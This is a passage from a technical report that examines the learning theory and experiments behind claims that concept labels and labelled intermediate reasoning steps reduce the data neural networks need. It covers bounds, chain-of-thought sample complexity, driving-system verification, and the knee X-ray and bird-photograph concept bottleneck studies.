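R(ĥ) ≤ (lowest R in H_τ) + 4ℜ(H_τ) + 2B√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of predictors can fit noise. A separate coin toss gives each training case a plus or a minus sign. Each predictor's score is its average of sign times loss, which is highest when its losses are high on the plus cases and low on the minus cases. The Rademacher complexity is the mean, over all possible coin tosses, of the highest score in the set. It is zero for a set containing one predictor. If losses lie between 0 and 1, it is a half for a set flexible enough to match any pattern of signs.

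Since H_τ is a subset of H, its complexity cannot be higher than that of H. But the restriction may exclude the best predictor and so raise the lowest achievable loss by ε. The bound improves if four times the fall in complexity exceeds ε. This is the same trade-off between estimation and approximation error as before, with complexity replacing the number of coefficients.

Wang and colleagues don't calculate how far the complexity falls, and it may not fall at all. A network could use one group of units to predict the concepts and another to predict the label, in which case the concept loss wouldn't constrain the label predictions. Their own model can do this to some extent, because an extra path lets it use the raw features as well as the concepts. H is the set of predictors available to the concept-guided architecture, so the theorem compares that architecture with and without the concept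 loss. It doesn't compare the architecture with a different standard model.

Bounds of this kind are also very loose on small samples. For m predictors with losses between 0 and 1, and n training cases, a standard result limits the complexity to √(2 ln m / n). With 50 training cases, cutting a million predictors to a thousand lowers the complexity term in the bound from 3.0 to 2.1. Since no loss can exceed 1, neither value limits the actual error. A real network can represent infinitely many predictors, so its complexity has to be estimated in other ways.

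The most serious gap is in Step 2, where C(h) is the concept loss on new cases, but training can only enforce a low concept loss on the n training cases. With few slides, a network may fit every concept label and still misjudge the concepts on new slides, in which case it isn't in H_τ. Closing this gap would require another bound, on the error in predicting concepts, with its own complexity term. The theorem leaves out the error from learning to detect the concepts, which was the bottleneck's largest source of error in the last section's linear example.

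If the concept loss acts as a regulariser, performance should be best at some intermediate weight. Wang and colleagues tried low and high weights on one version of their model. The average score fell from 75.0 to 73.5 out of 100, but scores varied between test splits with a standard deviation of 12 to 15 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

### When concept labels speed up training

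Wang and colleagues' other result concerns optimisation. Let g_y be the gradient of the label loss, the direction in which it rises fastest as the weights change. Let g_a be the gradient of the added losses, which consist of the concept losses and a term that makes parts of the network specialise. Each training step changes the weights by −η(g_y + g_a), where η is the learning rate. The proof assumes that the label loss has curvature of at most S, and that its gradient is steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum. It also needs two conditions on the added gradient:

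- alignment: g_y · g_a ≥ ρ‖g_y‖², for some ρ ≥ 0;
- limited size: ‖g_y + g_a‖² ≤ G‖g_y‖², for some G.

The guaranteed rate at which the label's training loss falls is then faster with the added losses than without them if

ρ > (Sη/2)(G − 1).

Suppose the two gradients have the same length and meet at 60 degrees. Then ρ is 0.5 and G is 3, and the condition holds when the learning rate is below 0.5/S. If they meet at a right angle, ρ is 0 and the condition never holds. Concept labels can therefore speed up training when learning the concepts also moves the weights in a direction that improves label predictions.

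The condition can easily hold even when the concept gradient adds no new information, though. If g_a were an exact copy of g_y, adding it would have the same effect as doubling the learning rate, yet ρ would be 1, G would be 4, and the condition would hold for any learning rate below 0.67/S. A fair comparison under plain gradient descent would therefore require tuning the learning rate separately with and without concepts.

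The result also does not cover error on new data, and its assumptions largely rule out regularisation in the usual sense. At the minimum of the label's training loss, g_y is zero, so the assumed limit on the size of g_a makes g_a zero too. The concept loss therefore cannot pull the network away from the best fit to the training labels, whereas weight decay does.

### Adding penalties to a concept model

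Other proofs concern further penalties on a model that already has concept labels. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add β·I(X;C) to the bottleneck's loss. The mutual information I(X;C) measures how much the predicted concepts reveal about the image. They analyse this penalty with a PAC-Bayes bound, in which complexity is the distance between a distribution over weights fixed before training and the distribution that training produces. A model that stays closer to its starting distribution has a smaller complexity term but may fit the training data less well. The net improvement in the bound is

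(distance saved) × [1/(2√(2NA)) − β],

where N is the number of training examples and A is at least ln(2√N/δ).

The bound improves only if β is smaller than 1/(2√(2NA)). With 6,000 examples, about the size of the bird training set, and δ = 0.05, that limit is at most 0.0016. Galliamov and colleagues used β = 0.5 in their main experiments, some 300 times as much, and at that value their formula makes the bound worse. The penalty still raised the accuracy of a joint bottleneck on bird species from 70.8 to about 72.7 per cent. But by their estimates of mutual information, the basic bottleneck's concepts shared less information with the image than those of the penalised versions. The compression that the proof relies on therefore doesn't seem to have caused the gain in accuracy.

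The capacity argument in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, outlined in the last section, has the same structure as the localisation theorem. In this paper, the penalty encourages the filters (pattern detectors) in one layer of the network to form groups, with similar responses within each group and different responses across groups. The paper represents complexity with a generic symbol and never calculates it. With the penalty, accuracy on bird species rose from 65.3 to 68.7 per cent, while accuracy on the concepts went from 90.8 to 90.6 per cent. These figures come from one training run with the penalty and one without.

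Both penalties resemble weight decay in that they use no labels beyond those the plain bottleneck already has. Gains from these penalties suggest that restrictions can help a concept-guided model, but are not evidence that concept labels themselves work by restriction.

### An exact result that seems to disagree

All the bounds above are upper limits. In the 2023 paper discussed in the last section, Hayashi and Sawada derived the exact leading term of the error, which is larger for the bottleneck than for the standard network.

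They studied Bayesian prediction, which averages over all possible settings of the weights in proportion to how plausible each setting is given the data. The error is the divergence between the true distribution of the outputs and the averaged prediction. When the number of training examples, n, is large, the error is close to κ/n, where κ is a constant called the learning coefficient. If every setting of the weights gives a different function, κ is half the number of weights.

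A linear network with 100 inputs, five hidden units and one output has 505 weights, but its κ is only 50 because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weight out of it, for example, doesn't change the function. The correct settings therefore take up a relatively large part of the space of weights, so they have a lot of influence on the Bayesian average. Concept labels remove this freedom by fixing what each hidden unit must compute. Only one setting is then correct, and κ rises to 252.5.

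Concept labels shrink the set of admissible solutions here, but the error goes up, which seems to count against the idea that they help by shrinking that set. The error is higher partly because, as the last section noted, the bottleneck's total also includes errors on the concepts. This way of counting errors may also contribute to Hayashi and Sawada's later finding that a hybrid with some unlabelled units has a lower error than a fully labelled bottleneck.

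The label's share of the error can be calculated separately. Assume that the label and the concepts have independent noise, as in the model, that the noise is equally large in each, and that the squared weights from concepts to label sum to 1. The label depends on the inputs through 100 coefficients. In five directions, which correspond to the weights from the concepts to the label, only the labels are informative, as in the standard network. In the other 95, the concept labels provide a second, equally accurate measurement of the same quantity, and combining the two measurements halves the error. The label's share of κ is therefore (5 + 95/2)/2, or about 26, compared with 50 for the standard network. If the concepts have no noise, it falls to 2.5, a twentieth of the standard network's value, which agrees with the limiting ratio k/d in the last section.

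The concept labels reduce the error in predicting the task label. A multitask network with five hidden units can represent the same functions as the bottleneck, and its task-label error falls by the same amount.

Hayashi and Sawada describe the bottleneck as a drastic change to the error and the multitask form as a mild one. They mean that the multitask formula is the standard network's with more outputs, and that it still depends on the number of hidden units, whereas the bottleneck's does not. This dependence can favour the multitask network. If the label and all five concepts depend on only three underlying quantities, a multitask network with three hidden units has a κ of 154.5, while the bottleneck's κ stays at about 252 because the bottleneck learns each concept separately.

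The multitask network's advantage shrinks as its hidden layer widens. When the five concepts are distinct, its κ rises from 252.5 with five hidden units to 275 with fifty. With 100 or more it reaches 300, the same as for six separate regressions, so learning the tasks together has no overall advantage. Caruana pointed out that extra tasks help only if the learner is already biased towards solutions that are useful for several tasks, and a linear Bayesian network this wide has no such bias. The nonlinear networks in the pneumonia experiment seem to have behaved differently. They had 30 inputs, and Caruana's preliminary tests suggested that multitask training would work somewhat better with as many as 512 hidden units than with the 64 used.

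## What does learning theory prove about labelled intermediate steps?

Learning theorists often study sample complexity, the smallest number of examples that guarantees a good predictor. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner will find a predictor that errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. This must hold for every distribution of inputs and for every possible true rule in a class that the learner knows beforehand.

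For yes-or-no answers, sample complexity depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of rules. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can shatter, meaning that for every way of assigning yes and no to those inputs, some rule in the class produces that assignment. For example, rules that call a knee severe if its bone-spur score is above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single knee either way, but no such rule calls a knee with score 1 severe and a knee with score 3 mild. Rules that compare a weighted sum of ten scores with a cut-off have a VC dimension of 11.

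If some rule in a class of VC dimension d is always right, the sample complexity is (d + log(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor. This formula applies to training on final answers. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) point out in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that it does not directly cover training on labelled intermediate steps, because the learner sees those steps in training but not at test time.

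### Splitting a driving system into modules

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) argues for human-defined intermediate steps in driverless cars. Engineers could train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, or they could split the job into modules with clear meanings, such as one that finds vehicles and another that reacts to those in dangerous positions.

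A self-driving car must fail extremely rarely, so its allowed failure rate, ε, is tiny. If a system fails once in 5 million moments of driving, a tester has to watch about 5 million moments to see one failure. With far fewer, the tester cannot distinguish it from a system that fails half as often. Checking an end-to-end system therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training one to take several orders of magnitude more.

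Modules can avoid this cost when an accident requires two things to go wrong at once. In their example, the car is at risk only if the detector misses a vehicle and that vehicle is in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead:

P(failure) = P(danger) × P(miss | danger) ≤ P(danger) × P(miss).

Suppose the detector misses a vehicle in 1 of every 10,000 moments, and a vehicle is in a dangerous position in 1 of every 1,000. The product of these probabilities is 1 in 10 million. A million recorded moments would contain about 100 misses and 1,000 dangerous positions, enough to estimate both probabilities well. The paper's formula then puts the chance of failure below 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ with 95 per cent confidence. A tester who looked only for complete failures, and saw none in the same million moments, could only put it below 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, a limit 77 times as high. In the paper's own example, three nearly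 independent events, each with a probability of about one in a million, have a joint probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The inequality holds only if the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua find this reasonable because dangerous vehicles are close and easy to see. But in fog, cars might be both harder to detect and more likely to come dangerously close. If misses were 100 times as common in dangerous moments, the modular limit would be higher than the direct one. To check for this, engineers would have to look for misses in dangerous moments, and they would again need millions of examples unless they could stage the danger on a test track.

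The whole car must also almost never fail when all its modules work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that such failures are negligible, like a sudden tyre explosion. This is the completeness assumption again. Measuring these failures directly would also take on the order of 1/ε examples.

Their proof is about checking a system, although the paper's abstract refers to training examples. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) describes the earlier result as one about verification, and Shashua co-wrote both papers. The result also applies poorly to concept bottlenecks. In the driving example, two events have to coincide, so their probabilities multiply, but in a bottleneck a single misread concept may be enough to make the label wrong, so errors can add up. Wies and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong final answer is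 at most the sum of the chances of error at each step, given correct earlier steps. With ten concepts and a label function that are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, that limit is 11 per cent.

### Learning a computation from its steps

Proofs about training came from research on language models, which often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) used a simple model of this process, in which a function f takes a string of bits and produces one more bit, which is added to the end of the string. The same f is then applied to the longer string, and so on for T steps, and the last bit is the answer. An end-to-end learner is trained on inputs and answers, while a learner with labelled steps is also given the intermediate bits. Both are tested only on the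 answer.

Joshi and colleagues proved that the sample complexity grows at most in proportion to T·D for end-to-end learning and at most in proportion to D·log T with labelled steps, where D is the VC dimension of the class that contains f. The bounds differ because the number of strings on which f's behaviour matters differs. With labelled steps, m examples involve only m·T strings, all of them known. Without those labels, each input could continue in up to 2ᵀ ways, so there may be as many as m·2ᵀ strings. A class of VC dimension D can label N strings in at most (eN/D)ᴰ ways. The logarithm of that number determines how many examples are needed, and it grows like D·log T with labelled steps and like D·T without them.

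Some classes need T·D examples when learned end to end. In the simplest version of Joshi and colleagues' construction, D is 1, and there are T possible inputs and T secret bits. Given input i, the function writes out the first T − 1 secret bits and then gives bit i as its answer. Let T be 100. After 49 examples, an end-to-end learner has to guess the answers for at least 51 inputs, so it gets about a quarter of all answers wrong. A single labelled chain reveals 99 of the 100 bits. The example is artificial, since the intermediate steps directly list nearly all the answers.

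Hanneke and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, end-to-end sample complexity can grow with T at essentially any rate from constant to linear. They also proved that with labelled steps it need not grow with T if the class has finite VC dimension. Their bound has an additional factor that can be exponential in D. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removed that factor, but its learning method is impractical.

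Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, then reached the same optimal rate for binary steps with a simple method. They train several predictors on random resamples of the data and take a majority vote at each step. A single predictor that fits all the training chains may still need a number of examples that grows with log T, because it can err at any of the T steps on a new input. Different predictors tend to err at different steps, so the majority is usually right at every step. With voting, the number of examples needed is of the same order as for learning a single step. For 100 steps and 95 per cent confidence, the method uses 12 predictors.

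### How much one labelled example reveals

If the class contains a finite number of functions, Joshi and colleagues' basic guarantee is the same with and without labelled steps. It depends on the number of functions but not on how quickly the labels eliminate wrong ones. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures that speed directly.

Consider every predictor whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For each one, find the probability q that its steps and answer all match the true ones on a random input. The information in a labelled example, I, is the smallest value of −ln q among these bad predictors. A bad predictor survives m examples with probability at most e^(−mI), so with |H| predictors in the class,

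m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I

examples are enough to eliminate all the bad ones with probability 1 − δ. Without labelled steps, I is replaced by roughly ε. The table applies the formula to a million predictors, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Inputs on which every bad predictor gives itself away | I | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (wrong answers only) | 0.010 | 1,673 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 160 |
| 30% | 0.357 | 48 |
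| 90% | 2.303 | 8 |

A predictor that misgrades one knee in 100 is hard to detect from grades alone. If it also misjudges at least one sign in 30 knees out of 100, we can detect it about 35 times as fast using the labelled signs. If the labelled steps are unrelated to the answer, I stays at about ε and the labels don't speed up detection.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure on small simulated machines. Each machine reads a string of ten symbols, moves from state to state as it reads, and accepts the string if the machine ends in a particular state. The labelled steps are the states it visits. The measure predicted that, for reaching zero error, one example with labelled steps would be as useful as about 600 without them. In simulations, labelled steps reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. The first few states provided most of the benefit.

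In a second simulation, a rule computed each new bit from a weighted sum of the previous eight, for 16 steps. The predicted reduction was about sixfold, and the measured reduction was about fivefold. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the task. In both simulations, the learner listed every predictor that fitted the data and picked one at random, which is very different from training a neural network.

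### When the data suffice but training fails

Labelled steps can also help a learner that already has enough data. Wies and colleagues studied a task in which the input is a string of random bits and the answer is whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. With 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible choices of 32 positions. Each wrong choice gives the wrong answer on half of all strings, so every example eliminates about half of the wrong choices that remain. After 65 examples, there is about a 95 per cent chance that only the right choice is left.

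Yet networks trained by gradient descent, which improve in small steps, cannot learn this task efficiently from the answers alone. A choice with 31 of the 32 positions right does no better than chance, so the network gets no sign that it is close. Wies and colleagues also label the intermediate results. The first labels show whether each pair of relevant positions contains an odd or even number of ones, the next show the same for each pair of pairs, and so on, so each label depends on only two earlier values. They proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the task from these labels in a number of training steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the string.

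Joshi and colleagues found a similar gap for repeated rules based on weighted sums. They proved that linear programming can learn these rules from labelled steps, whereas no efficient algorithm can learn them from answers alone if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They could not determine whether labelled steps reduce the number of examples required.

These results are an extreme form of the easier optimisation described in the last section. They also make learning curves harder to interpret, because a standard model that does badly on 500 images may have failed to find the right predictor even though those images contain enough information to identify it.

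### From reasoning steps to human concepts

The results about T have little bearing on a typical concept-guided model, which has only two stages. The theory also assumes that every step uses the same function, so each labelled step is another example of that function. In the knee model, recognising a bone spur, recognising a narrowed joint and assigning a grade are different functions. Joshi and colleagues note that when every step has its own function, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of steps, even if every step is labelled. Their end-to-end bound for that case is only a factor of log T larger.

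Altabaa and colleagues' 2025 measure, I, applies more directly, since the labelled steps can be any additional outputs, including concepts. But I depends on the bad predictor that is hardest to detect. In a bottleneck, this may be a predictor that gets every concept right but combines them wrongly. Concept labels cannot detect that error, so I is again approximately ε.

Concept labels can still help, because few predictors may be bad in this way. Suppose there are a million candidates for g, the function from image to concepts, and ten for f, the function from concepts to label. Suppose also that every wrong g misjudges a concept on at least 30 per cent of inputs. With final labels alone, the same reasoning as before requires 1,902 examples for 1 per cent error. With concept labels, a few dozen examples eliminate the wrong candidates for g, and 517 eliminate the wrong candidates for f. Concept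 labels therefore reduce the number of examples required by less than a factor of four, and most of the remaining examples are needed to learn how to combine the concepts.

In the linear example two sections ago, learning to detect the concepts was the harder part, and concepts helped only because the label was noisy. These theorems mostly assume no noise, and that some function in the known class reproduces every step and every answer. The steps need to determine the answer only in combination with the input. Because f has access to the input at every step, the setting resembles a hybrid more than a strict bottleneck.

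Even under these assumptions, the steps can be harder to learn than the answer. Joshi and colleagues construct a class in which the input determines which of D unrelated bits is the first step, and the second step, which is the answer, is always 0. No method can reliably learn the first step from fewer than D/2 examples, but the answer can be learned without any. Labels for the first step neither help nor hurt here. A milder version would arise if radiologists labelled ten signs but the grade depended on only one.

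Labelled intermediate steps can make learning worse when no function in the class reproduces them. Altabaa and colleagues give an example in which some function in the class gets every answer right, but every function gets at least one step wrong on every input. If training counts an example as wrong whenever any part of it is wrong, all the functions look equally bad, and the learner may pick one that gives useless answers. Training on the answers alone would have worked. The joint loss in a concept bottleneck model is less prone to this failure because it scores the final answer separately from the concepts, so it can still favour functions that predict the answer well.

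Even correct labels can make learning harder if they come from different people. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies two sources that always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps. Learning from either source alone is easy. When each source labels a different part of the data, learning can become computationally intractable, again under cryptographic assumptions, even if every example is marked with its source. The learner can imitate each source on the examples that source labelled, but may be unable to tell which one to imitate on a new input. Data from two hospitals that agree on knee grades but score bone spurs by different conventions could create a similar problem.

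## What happened on knee X-rays and bird photographs when training data were cut?

The claim that concept labels save training data comes mainly from one set of experiments, which Koh and colleagues ran in 2020 on knee X-rays and bird photographs. They found a large saving on the X-rays and almost none on the photographs.

### The images and the networks

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 images from 4,172 patients, each showing one knee at one of five visits over four years. They split the data into 21,340 images for training, 3,709 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 11,320 for testing, keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

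Radiologists scored bone spurs and hardened bone separately on the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and the shin bone, and joint space narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee, which gives ten concepts. Koh and colleagues dropped eight rarer signs.

Apart from joint space narrowing, the radiologists had scored these signs only in patients who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. Because the signs then could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, the researchers merged the two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

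The bird photographs come from CUB, a public dataset of 11,788 pictures of 200 species. About half are for training, and Koh and colleagues set aside a fifth of those for validation, which left about 24 training pictures per species. A crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds had marked 312 attributes in each picture. Different workers described similar birds differently, so one might call a belly red and another might call it reddish brown.

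To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures were labeled "black wings", all of them got that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had.

Koh and colleagues started both tasks with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. For the knees, they retrained the last 12 convolutional layers of ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and used a three-layer network to predict the grade from the ten scores. For the birds, they retrained all of Inception-v3, a larger network, and used a single linear layer to predict the species from the attributes.

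### Results with all the training data

The knee figures below are root mean square errors, in grades. The bird figures are the percentage of pictures the model assigned to the wrong species. The ranges are two standard deviations across runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Knee error | Bird error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0 ± 1.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3 ± 0.6 |
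| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9 ± 0.6 |
| Standard | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| Standard, without the narrow layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 17.3 ± 0.3 |
| Multitask | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2 ± 0.2 |

On knee X-rays, the sequential and joint bottleneck models had an error 0.023 of a grade lower than the standard model's, a reduction of about 5 per cent. The multitask model, which has no bottleneck, achieved about 70 per cent of that reduction. On bird photographs, the multitask model had the lowest error of all, and every bottleneck model had a higher error than the standard model. Having to predict the species from the attributes alone therefore raised the error on birds by more than the attribute labels lowered it.

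Later experiments on the full bird dataset agree closely with these results. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, report errors of 17.7 per cent for the standard model, 19.9 for the joint bottleneck, 23.7 for the sequential one and 24.0 for the independent one. They also trained the joint bottleneck with a second output that predicts the species directly from the shared features. This output helps shape the features during training, but the final prediction still comes only from the concepts. With this addition, the joint bottleneck's error fell to 16.4 per cent, lower than the standard model's. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, tested concept models on the birds and two other image datasets, and found that stricter bottlenecks, which pass on only yes-or-no concept values, often lose accuracy on the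 final task.

The multitask gain probably depends on the weight of the concept loss, and Koh and colleagues tried several values for it. Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2020) note in *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation* that models trained on several tasks are sensitive to the relative weights of those tasks. If the attribute loss has too much weight, the shared features could become less useful for telling species apart.

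### Results with less data

For the learning curves, Koh and colleagues retrained the models on random subsets of the training data. They sampled the X-rays uniformly, and sampled the bird photographs within each species so that all 200 species kept similar numbers of pictures.

On knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data (roughly 5,300 of 21,340 images) matched a standard model trained on all of it. On bird photographs, the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard model with small training sets, but not with larger ones. The independent and sequential bottlenecks were less accurate than both the joint bottleneck and the standard model at every training set size.

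On the knee X-rays, the sequential bottleneck's error fell from about 0.44 with a quarter of the training data to 0.418 with all of it, a reduction of only about 5 per cent. Because error changed so little with more data, the fourfold reduction in data needed and the gain of 0.023 of a grade are nearly the same result.

Koh and colleagues may have cut the number of X-rays without losing many patients. The training set has nearly nine X-rays per patient, so if they drew X-rays individually, a random quarter would still include about 2,250 of the 2,456 patients. The experiment would then show the effect of having fewer X-rays of almost the same people. A hospital with X-rays from only 600 patients would have much less variety in its training data, and using concepts could reduce the amount of data needed there by more or less than in the experiment.

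To save computation, Koh and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings on the full data and reused them for every subset, although they used a reduced validation set to decide when to stop training each model. Viering and Loog advise retuning at every size. Reusing the settings probably put the sequential bottleneck at a disadvantage in the main knee result, where it matched the standard model with a quarter of the data, because only the standard model was trained on the amount of data the settings were chosen for. Retuning might have let the bottleneck match the standard model with even fewer X-rays.

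The bird result is more open to doubt. Both models were trained on small sets with borrowed settings, so a slight lead for one could mean only that the settings happened to suit it better. The joint bottleneck also depends on the concept weight λ, and the best value for 24 pictures per species may not be the best for five.

A bigger gap is that Koh and colleagues published no learning curve for the multitask model. Such a curve would have helped to separate the effect of the concept labels from that of the bottleneck. The multitask model's results on the full data suggest that it would also have needed fewer X-rays.

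### Why the knees gained more

A knee's grade depends almost entirely on the signs that serve as concepts. *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026), a paper on automatic knee grading, lists bone spurs, joint space narrowing, hardened bone and deformity as the basis of the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. In *Knee-xRAI*, Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) built a grading system that measures the first three separately and then combines them. Joint space narrowing had the most influence on the grade, spurs added a consistent amount and hardened bone added little.

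Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured how well the ten concepts alone predict the grade. A model given the radiologists' scores instead of an X-ray had an error of only 0.16. Part of this accuracy may come from the zeros that Koh and colleagues entered for patients who never reached grade 2, since any spur score above zero shows that the patient reached that grade at some visit. Even so, a bottleneck on these concepts loses very little information about the grade.

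The concepts also vary between knees with the same grade. A standard model gets the same number for two such knees, while a concept-guided model gets ten scores for each, which show where they differ.

Margeloiu and colleagues also trained bottlenecks on the knee X-rays and got almost the same errors as Koh and colleagues, 0.42 for joint and sequential training and 0.44 for independent training. They then trained models with only one of the ten concepts.

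| Information used | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' scores | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With a single concept, the joint bottleneck did far better than the radiologists' true score for that concept would allow, a clear case of concept leakage. The sequential bottleneck did much worse with one concept than with ten, so it seems to rely on the full set. Since the fourfold reduction in training data came from the sequential bottleneck, the kind of leakage seen in the joint bottleneck cannot easily explain it.

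The linear analysis earlier in the report doesn't explain the saving well either. In that analysis, the bottleneck reduces only the error that comes from noise in the label. On knees this noise is small, with a variance of about 0.16², or 0.026, while the sequential bottleneck's total squared error is 0.175. If most of that total is unavoidable, the formula predicts a saving of roughly 15 per cent of the X-rays, but Koh and colleagues observed 75 per cent. The concept labels probably helped in ways that a linear model leaves out, such as guiding the network to the edges of the joint or making it easier to train.

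### What a label per species can teach

The majority vote gave all pictures of a species the same 112 labels. The labels show which species share a wing colour or a beak shape, but they contain no information about an individual picture beyond its species.

That knowledge could still help when pictures are scarce. With five pictures per species, a network has at least 50 examples of each attribute, because every attribute belongs to at least ten species. Li and colleagues' coarse labels, such as "tree" for a maple, improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a similar reason.

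*Learning Compositional Representations for Few-Shot Recognition* (2018) offers some support from bird photographs. It used attributes labelled once per category to regularise a network's features, and with those features the network could learn new categories from fewer examples. This test is more favourable than Koh and colleagues' learning curve because the network is first trained on other categories, and only the new ones have few examples.

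Another experiment by Koh and colleagues shows that sharing attributes across species can reduce errors when backgrounds change. They cut the birds out of their pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in its own kind of scene during training. At test time they shuffled the scenes. The standard model got 62.7 per cent of the birds wrong, against 48.2 per cent for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6 per cent for the sequential one. Because species shared attributes, each attribute appeared against at least ten kinds of background in training, which made the background a poor guide to the attribute.

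Similar coincidences arise by chance in a small training set, for instance when all five pictures of a gull include water. But water often helps identify gulls in the test pictures too, which may be why the bottlenecks gained so little on the ordinary bird data.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines another weakness of the labels. The labels for a species agree with the original annotations of its individual pictures only about 82 per cent of the time, because legs may be hidden, females may differ from males, and the crowdworkers made mistakes. A model that described each picture exactly as its annotator did would therefore score about 82 per cent on Koh and colleagues' concepts, but their bottlenecks scored about 97 per cent. To score that high, a network has to recognise the species, or something close to it, and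 then supply its typical attributes, including those not visible in the picture.

Saralajew and colleagues found direct signs of this. They built a model that computes each concept from a small patch of the picture, and checked which patch it used. When the concept labels were assigned per species, the model often used the head as evidence for concepts about the body, wings and tail. This was much less common when each picture had its own labels. The head is a good clue to the species, and under the majority vote the species determines every other attribute label.

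On birds, then, the concept loss largely duplicates the species loss. That would explain why it adds little to what the model learns from the species labels, and may also explain why the independent and sequential bottlenecks do badly. The 112 concept labels in principle identify the species perfectly, but a concept error of 3.4 per cent means nearly four wrong attributes per picture, enough to confuse two similar species. Joint training can adjust the predicted concept values to keep such species apart.

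### Would labels for each picture work better?

Saralajew and colleagues compared bird labels assigned per species with the original annotations, which were made per picture. They used a joint bottleneck with the same pictures and the same 112 attributes. Species accuracy was 72.6 per cent with labels per species and 58.2 per cent with labels per picture. One might have expected the opposite if the knees did well because their labels describe individual images.

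The original annotations are noisy and leave out much of what identifies a bird. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotations alone, the best one identified the species correctly in 37.5 per cent of pictures. The majority vote removes noise and makes the concepts complete, but it also removes everything specific to the individual picture. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also attributes better overall performance to the vote, because the original labels are so noisy.

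The knee concepts both describe the individual image and nearly determine the grade. Expert annotation must partly explain these advantages, although a single radiologist scored most of the signs, while two read each grade and the joint space. Comparing knees with birds cannot show which advantage matters more, because the tasks also differ in the number of classes, the networks and the size of the training set (about 5,000 X-rays in the reduced knee set, slightly more than all the bird pictures used for training).

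### Later learning curves

Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, plotted new learning curves for the bird photographs. They searched for settings at each of six training-set sizes, which fixed one weakness of the original design. They compared a standard model, a bottleneck model and several hybrids, all built on a ResNet-18 whose pretrained layers they left unchanged. The hybrids were generally the most accurate.

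This is evidence that concept labels can help on small sets of bird pictures, but the reason is unclear. Even with all the training data, about half of the test pictures had at least 15 of their 112 attributes predicted wrongly, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as guessing, so the hybrids' advantage is very unlikely to have come from accurate concepts. The search was also limited to six trials per model at the full training size, and each result is an average of three runs. In the abstract of the published version, *Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl (2026) still reports that hybrids can outperform standard models but no longer singles out sparse data.

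Navon and colleagues tested the multitask approach with five or ten labelled pictures per species. Their method learns to combine the attribute losses in a way that improves species predictions on a separate set of pictures. They report that it consistently outperformed the competing methods, so attributes can help on very small training sets without a bottleneck if their losses are suitably weighted.

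No one appears to have published a replication of the knee curve. Margeloiu and colleagues trained only on the full dataset and did not include a standard model. Limited access to the data may partly explain the lack of replication. Researchers have to apply for the X-rays, and Opsahl and Antun point out that the processed version is not directly available. They add that the original processing took several terabytes of memory and hundreds of processor cores.

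## Does the advantage appear in other medical tasks?

Nobody seems to have repeated the knee X-ray sweep, so the best further evidence comes from other medical images. A study of childhood brain tumours comes closest to a full comparison of learning curves. Most of the other medical studies compare models at only one training-set size.

### Brain tumours

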